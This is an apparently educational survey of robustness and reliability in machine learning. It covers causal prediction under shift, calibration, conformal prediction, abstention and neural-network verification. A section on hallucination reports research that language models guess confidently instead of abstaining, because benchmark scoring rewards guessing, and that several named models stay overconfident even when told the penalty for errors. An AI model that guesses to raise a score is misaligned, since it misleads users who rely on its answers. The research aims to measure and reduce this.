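| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using only the causes is never the best choice here, because one of the symptoms is also stable. Methods that compare training environments may not find the better options. Suppose the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction identifies that cause but misses the other. A predictor based on the first cause alone has an error of 2 + t², or 11 when t is 3. IRM uses every feature here, just as ordinary training does.

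The hospital knows the causal graph but not t, so it has two candidates: everything, or everything except the shifted symptom. The number of labelled cases it needs depends on the risk margin Δ, the difference between the candidates' errors in the new population. With M candidates and n labelled cases, Kostin and colleagues prove that their procedure can find the best candidate if Δ is larger than a constant times

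log(M) / n

provided that there is plenty of training data, that n is at least roughly the number of features, and that the best candidate is good enough. At t = 3 the margin is 1.33 − 0.50 = 0.83, and at t = 1 it is 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06. The smaller shift therefore requires about 15 times as many labelled cases. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. With fewer than about 1/Δ cases, any method risks an extra error of the order of Δ. This matters less than it may seem, because a small margin also means that choosing the wrong candidate does little harm.

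Picking the candidate with the fewest errors on the labelled cases may require a much larger margin, of the order of √(log(M) / n). For 100 cases, 1/n is 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.1. The procedure instead uses half of the cases to train a new predictor from scratch and drops every candidate that differs too much from it. It uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, drops those far from the combination, and repeats. If the first step drops every candidate, the procedure returns the predictor trained on the hospital's own cases, so a bad list of candidates does little harm.

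The proof does not require the candidates to come from causal knowledge, but causal knowledge helps by shortening the list and making it more likely to contain a good predictor. In a test on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so the researchers used all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes as candidates. Cutting such a list to two candidates would reduce both log(M) and the number of cases the formula requires by a factor of nine. Knowing the causes is therefore most useful when the shift is large and labelled cases are scarce.

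### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to adapt to many shifts without any new data. They prove that if it always makes nearly the best decision, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines its payoff. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, and steering a car does not.
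- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent copes with every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it.
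- After each shift, the agent's expected payoff is at most δ below the best possible.

The agent may know which shift has occurred. If δ is 0, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its payoff, except in some finely tuned cases. If δ is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such shifts.

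The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether an unseen person is ill. We tell it that the person has been made ill with probability q, and has otherwise been exposed to a chemical. Let p be the unknown probability that exposure causes illness. The person is then ill with probability

q + (1 − q)p

and the best guess changes from "healthy" to "ill" when this reaches one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. If we repeat the test with people whom we have kept away from the chemical and the change comes at q = 0.444, their probability of illness is 0.1. We have learned that exposure doubles the risk without seeing a single patient, because the agent could not have guessed so well without this information.

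The agent has "learned" the causal model in the sense that an observer could work it out from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not imply that any part of the network represents the model, or that anyone could find such a part by examining activations. A real agent will meet only some of the required shifts, so Richens and Everitt expect that an observer could work out only a less complete causal model from its decisions. They also expect the theorem to extend to agents whose actions change their environment.

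The theorem is compatible with the results of Nastl and Hardt, whose models were tested on a few natural shifts rather than every possible one. It also doesn't imply that models should predict from causes alone. An agent with a full causal model can use symptoms too, because the model describes how the illness produces them. In the skin cancer example, an agent given the value of t could subtract it from the shifted symptom and keep the error at 0.33 however large the shift.

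The theorem also implies a limit on what developers can achieve with training data alone. Data on two correlated variables from a single environment usually fit causation in either direction, so no amount of such data can prepare a model for every shift in both variables unless the developer adds assumptions that settle the direction.

### Robustness and other requirements

People also want models to be fair, private and explainable, and improving one of these properties often worsens another. In a 2026 position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte and colleagues describe each property as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes:

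| Requirement | Behaviour should stay the same when |
|---|---|
| Fairness | a protected attribute changes |
| Privacy | one person's record enters or leaves the training data |
| Robustness | the environment changes |
| Explainability | irrelevant details change, while relevant changes have predictable effects |

They argue that the properties conflict because these demands can be incompatible, and that a causal graph shows which demands can be met together. A developer could then block only the causal paths that people consider unfair, as with the path-specific effects in the loan example.

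Their simulation predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects this outcome directly, through laboratory results and through type of insurance, and the researchers treat only the laboratory route as legitimate. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in the artefacts they leave in the data, which have no effect on it. One method penalises any difference between the average predictions for the two age groups. This penalty does not distinguish the laboratory route from the insurance route, so it weakens both and reduces accuracy. A model based on the graph uses only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity. It ranked first of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability.

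The set-up explains much of this success, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They measured explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory results and hospital identity, so a model that uses nothing else automatically scores 100%. They measured both fairness and privacy through insurance type, so removing it improves both. Only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, which may account for its accuracy. They also wrote the causal graph themselves, whereas a real hospital would have to work it out.

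The general argument is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the conflicts it discusses are between one requirement and accuracy, which is not an invariance requirement. The paper does include a conflict between two requirements, in which noise added for privacy harms predictions for small groups more than for large ones. A graph could help there if it showed where less noise would be enough. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain, since stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and people may object to a decision even when it is based on a real cause. Even in their own simulation, the model built from the correct graph did worse at a hospital absent from training than a method that used less knowledge of the causes but was trained on more varied hospitals.

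## Can a model signal when it is likely to be wrong?

A network that misreads X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital does less harm if it flags the images it is likely to get wrong, so that a radiologist can read them instead. This requires a confidence score for each prediction. Most classifiers output a probability for every label, and a language model can state one if asked. These probabilities are useful only if they have a known relation to how often the model is right.

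### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. To measure how far a model falls short of this, a tester sorts N predictions into groups with similar confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence.

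Suppose a network reads 100 X-rays. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right. It is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

This network gets 72 images right. Another network might get the same number right but report 72% confidence on every image. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the radiologist choose which images to check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats calibration and ranking as separate properties. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The perfectly calibrated network scores 0.5, the same as ranking at random, and the first network scores 0.62.

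The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first network scores 0.198 and the perfectly calibrated one scores 0.202.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled cases, a developer can fit a curve that converts the model's scores into more accurate probabilities. But if the curve always rises, it keeps the predictions in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

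### Answering fewer cases

A model abstains if it declines to answer, for example because its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also leaves more cases for someone else. In this invented example, the model's errors are concentrated among its less confident answers:

| Cases answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
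| All 100 | 18 | 18% |
| The 80 most confident | 8 | 10% |
| The 50 most confident | 2 | 4% |

If the confidence scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the error rate would stay at about 18% no matter how many cases the model declined.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

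p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Applying this rule requires calibrated confidence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated model does not abstain at the intended threshold, whatever its abstention rate. The paper also recommends reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy, since 85% accuracy means something different if the model declined 40% of the questions rather than 5%.

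### Conformal prediction

The error rates in the table come from one sample, and the next 100 patients may be less lucky. Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a statistical guarantee. Instead of abstaining, the model outputs a set of labels, which grows when it is uncertain. The most common version, split conformal prediction, dates from the early 2000s and has four steps:

1. *Score.* Choose a measure of how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
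2. *Calibration set.* Set aside n labelled cases that the model has not trained on, and compute the score of the true label in each.
3. *Threshold.* Choose an error rate α. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. *Prediction set.* For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

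Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives an X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for a healthy chest, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 96%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The method also works when the model predicts a number. The score is then the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the set is an interval. If the threshold is 2.5 mmHg and a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12.5 mmHg, the interval runs from 10 to 15 mmHg.

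The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition. If the new patient's score and the 99 calibration scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, and the set then contains the true label. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, is therefore 90%.

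Like the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, this one holds for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets, which may be too large to be useful. With fewer than nine calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and every set must contain all the labels. The calibration cases must also be separate from the training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) justifies the method by assuming that the two are independent. A network that has memorised the calibration cases would give their true labels unusually low scores, and the threshold would be too low for new patients.

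The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital computes its threshold from only one set, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, so 87% coverage would not be unusual.

### Coverage for each person

Coverage is an average over people as well. If coverage is 95% for 80% of patients and 70% for the other 20%, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and a 90% guarantee holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

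A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee for people with exactly her features. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can usefully provide this without further assumptions. If the features vary continuously, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible population must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient. The calibration set almost certainly contains nobody with exactly her age, weight and blood values. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, data about other people cannot rule out any outcome for her.

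Barber and colleagues studied the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A method can meet this requirement by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fell in a single group of 10%, that group would still have 95% coverage. But the intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to guarantee that coverage in every such group.

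A hospital can manage this problem by listing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. In the example with coverages of 95% and 70%, patients in the smaller group would get larger sets, the others would get smaller ones, and coverage would be about 90% in both groups. Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. The guarantee does not extend to unlisted groups or to individuals within a group.

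### When the new patients are different

Suppose another hospital uses the same model and threshold, but its mix of patients is reversed, so 20% belong to the group with 95% coverage and 80% to the group with 70%. Overall coverage drops to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged. The proof no longer applies because the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

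Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for such a change. It weights each calibration case by how common such patients are at the new hospital relative to the original one. Here, the weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for the group that became rarer and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the other. The threshold becomes a weighted version of the 90th smallest score, which restores average coverage at the new hospital to at least 90%. Coverage may still differ between the two groups.

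The weights must be known or estimated, which is difficult when patients differ in many features. The method also assumes that patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both hospitals. If a new scanner changes how pneumonia looks on the image, reweighting old cases will not restore the guarantee. A hospital that can label 99 of its own cases avoids both problems by computing a new threshold from them.

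The guarantee can survive a mild departure from exchangeability in a weaker form. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) replaces the target of 1 − α with 1 − α − η, where η allows for the departure. If η is 3 percentage points, a target of 90% becomes a guarantee of 87%. Using this result requires some knowledge of how the data depart from exchangeability.

### Removing claims from a text

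A language model has far too many possible answers to list in a prediction set. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, control the error rate by making the answer less specific. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is less likely to be wrong than a sentence that names the farm, because it would be true wherever in Kentucky he was born.

In the experiments, GPT-4 answers a question and splits the answer into separate claims. It also writes five alternative answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of alternatives that contain it. The method removes every claim whose score is below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text.

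The researchers use calibration answers to set the score below which claims are removed. Suppose an answer contains four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, where the score is the number of alternatives that contain the claim, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. A threshold of 3 is the lowest that leaves no false claim, though it also removes the true claim with a score of 1. The researchers find this lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer, then choose among the thresholds as in ordinary split conformal prediction. With 25 calibration answers and an error rate of 20%, they take the 21st smallest. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least an 80% probability of containing no false claim.

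Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. At first, about 25% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, around 75% of answers were fully correct at first, and removing a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps gave a similar gain.

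The researchers also split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average results closely matched the targets, but the results of individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer with only 25 checked answers could therefore easily end up with 70% correct answers instead of 80%.

The guarantee does not cover what the answer leaves out, and an empty answer counts as correct. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name. The shortened text mentioned only a blues guitarist, so it would not help someone asking about the football player. The proof also assumes that merging the claims neither adds nor removes any. Annotators decided which claims counted as true, and in this study they accepted subjective statements. A threshold calibrated on well-known people may be too low for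 obscure ones.

The method also judges each claim separately, which is a problem for reasoning. If it removes the second step of a proof, the third may be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must also be coherent.

The number of true claims kept depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones, and many signals do this badly. One is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer. In a comparison on six sets of questions, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61 for this signal, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

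### Why language models guess

Filtering would matter less if models declined questions they could not answer, but they often produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Suppose a sentence begins "Her birthday is", and the training data contain no information about this person. The best prediction gives every possible date the same probability. A model that picks a date with these probabilities is perfectly calibrated but wrong 364 times out of 365.

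Kalai and colleagues derive a general bound by comparing writing with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test uses equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and counts a statement as accepted if the model's probability for it is above a certain level. Even if all the training text is true, then roughly

share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

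with small corrections, one of which allows for poor calibration. Facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify and so produce many errors, whereas spelling produces few.

For such facts, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. This share estimates the probability that the next fact will be new to the model, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem includes corrections that lower this bound, more so for small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, it gives 18% with 100 million training examples but only about 8% with one million.

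The bound does not make hallucination inevitable, because developers train models further after pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations persist after this later training because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

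*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models tested on 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% but wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with −4.8 points per 100 questions compared with −56.2 for o4-mini.

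The researchers propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can abstain when a wrong guess would lose points and guess otherwise. They also tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, which is to ask a model the same question twice and have it abstain if the answers are inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions stated no penalty. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

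| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, including a penalty of zero, the safeguard improved the score of all four models. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering. This is evidence that the models are overconfident even when told the penalty for a mistake.

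The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile can depend on the scoring rule. It does not test whether models trained under a different rule would hallucinate less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has some evidence on that. About 3% of the model's reinforcement learning rewarded it for answering factual questions only when it knew the answer. As training progressed, the rate of confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions classified as known stayed about the same.

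Such training can build on signals that models already have. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found that chat models' poorly calibrated probabilities still help identify wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions and then gave it the option to abstain. The effect of confidence on abstention was about ten times that of any alternative, such as question difficulty. Because this result is a correlation, the researchers also intervened on the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B.

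### Abstention in current models

Calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. A benchmark that tests whether models abstain at the right time has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) does this with difficult factual questions that models answer without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. When the company Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The update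 removed questions that most models could answer, so the questions have not become easier.

Much of that score comes from knowledge rather than abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that it answers about 12% incorrectly. Of the 21% it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer to more than half instead of abstaining or answering in part.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without much knowledge, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A user choosing between such models needs a measure of their knowledge as well as their hallucination rates, and needs to know how much harm a wrong answer would do.

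## What can be proved about a network's behaviour?

Conformal prediction limits a model's average error rate on cases like those used for calibration. It does not protect against someone who searches for an altered X-ray that changes the diagnosis. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. A proof that covers every permitted change can rule them out.

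Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the problem in general terms. The user supplies a network f, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier then has to decide whether there is any x such that

x meets the input condition and f(x) is unsafe

A network is safe for all inputs that meet a given condition if none of them produces an unsafe output. An input that meets the condition and does produce one is a counterexample. For an image classifier, the condition usually allows each colour value in a given picture to change by up to some amount ε, and an output is unsafe if another label gets the highest score. A network that is safe under this condition is called locally robust at that picture.

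### Bounding the output

There are far too many altered pictures to try them all, so verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output. The simplest method starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each activation, one layer at a time.

Intervals are quick to compute but often much too wide. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal ReLU(x), which is max(0, x). Each activation lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places h₁ − h₂ between −1 and 1, although the difference is always 0. The interval is too wide because the method ignores the activations' shared dependence on x. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

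Linear relaxation keeps x in the calculation. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ gives

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

The right-hand side can still reach 1 when α = 0, but when α = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound is ½ for every x. Exchanging h₁ and h₂ gives a lower bound of −½, so the range is half as wide as before.

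Branching on the sign of x removes the rest of the error. If x is negative, both activations are 0, and otherwise both equal x. The difference is therefore exactly 0 for every input.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible. If they are still too loose, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, treats the two signs as separate cases, and uses more adjustable numbers, β, to build each case's condition into the bounds. It can process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

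### Why the exact problem is hard

Each split can double the number of cases. Twenty undecided ReLUs allow about a million combinations of signs, and 300 allow more than 10⁹⁰. A verifier can usually discard most of them early, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A method that solved every instance quickly would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

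One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A network with one hidden layer can encode such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network includes a term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the output is the sum of all these terms, it can be 0 exactly when the list can be satisfied. Deciding whether the output can be 0 therefore solves 3-SAT.

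This result concerns the worst case, and many real instances are easier. The latest verification competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either by a proof or by a counterexample. A deliberately simple entrant, which searched for counterexamples and otherwise relied on linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551. It also ran without a graphics processor, so branching does not explain the whole difference.

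The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
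| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. The shares in the table do not measure how often such networks are safe, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed easy cases.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases are easier because they allow changes to only a few pixels. The transformers have fewer than 100,000 weights but are much harder to verify, because attention multiplies activations together and linear bounds on these products are loose. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these transformers by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard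 operation with a simpler one.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. One verifier, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, which would be a large advance if they are correct. However, the benchmark contains few or no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten faulty results elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the same network may label an input very close to a decision boundary differently on different machines.

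### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the predicted label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy under a strong attack, which is always at least as high. An image that the network still classifies correctly under the attack may have a counterexample that the attack missed.

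Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best current classifiers. Their training penalised the errors that interval bounds allow, which makes the networks easier to verify. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255.

| Images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
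| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

For changes of up to 2, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. If every case that timed out were safe, the wide network would score 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

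Networks trained for certification are also less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the network trained to withstand changes of 8 out of 255 classifies 57% correctly. A change of that size is still barely visible, and these proofs do not cover a rotated picture or a different camera.

Developers can also build networks that limit how much the output changes as the input changes. Suppose no label's score can change by more than 1 when the input moves a distance of 1. If the top label leads by 1, its lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays the top label within a distance of 0.5. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, cited in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026) extends this approach to models with a billion weights.

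### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. It turns a classifier f into a classifier g, which makes many noisy copies of the input, runs f on each, and outputs the most common label. The noise for each colour value is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p be the probability that f gives the top label to a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g gives the same label to every input within a distance of

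R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The formula follows from what a small move can do to the noisy copies. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the probability of the top label then falls to

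Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, the label's probability starts at 90% and stays at or above 75% when the input moves by 0.3. With a move of 0.64, it may fall to 50%, and another label could become the prediction.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 0.64 could mean changing one value by 0.64 or changing all of them by about 0.012, which is about 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

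The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to compute a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. If 9,000 of the copies get the top label, the limit is about 0.89, and the radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the radius could not exceed about 1.6.

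The certificate holds for the smoothed classifier g but not for the original network f, which may still change its label after a tiny alteration to the image. A hospital that wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f many times for every scan. The network also has to recognise noisy images, and adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports recent results for a method based on smoothing. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy is 85.4%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 is 44.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, ordinary accuracy is 72.3%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 32.7%. On a set of chest X-rays, certified accuracy is 61.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.0. Other methods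 first remove the noise with an image-generating model. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), these outperform the paper's own method on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long.

### Language models

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier without access to a language model's internals may have to try every possible prompt, and that there are far too many to try. A practical proof therefore needs a set of texts whose structure the verifier can use.

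Small balls around an input provide such a set for images but fit text badly. A small ball around the embedding of the word piece "safe" (the list of numbers that represents it) may contain no other word, in which case the certificate covers only the original text. A ball large enough to include "secure" may also include "unsafe", along with many points that correspond to no word. Limiting how quickly a model's output can change does not help much either. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, the limits become looser with every layer and prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to carry out algorithms.

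The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate the difficulty. Their designers paraphrased each sentence, embedded the paraphrases with a separate language model, and found the smallest box containing all the embeddings. The task was to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Of 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a counterexample, but a counterexample need not be the embedding of any sentence. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced its input.

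In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build their sets from synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, and let the word vary within it. Ten words with five options each give nearly ten million texts, and one proof would cover them all. But the bounds become too loose as they pass through a full model. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose verifying each block of layers separately, then checking that each block's outputs lie within the inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets they can handle are still about five times too small.

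A better verifier would not be enough, because no verifier can prove that a prediction stays the same when it changes, and it often does. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several next words can be reasonable.

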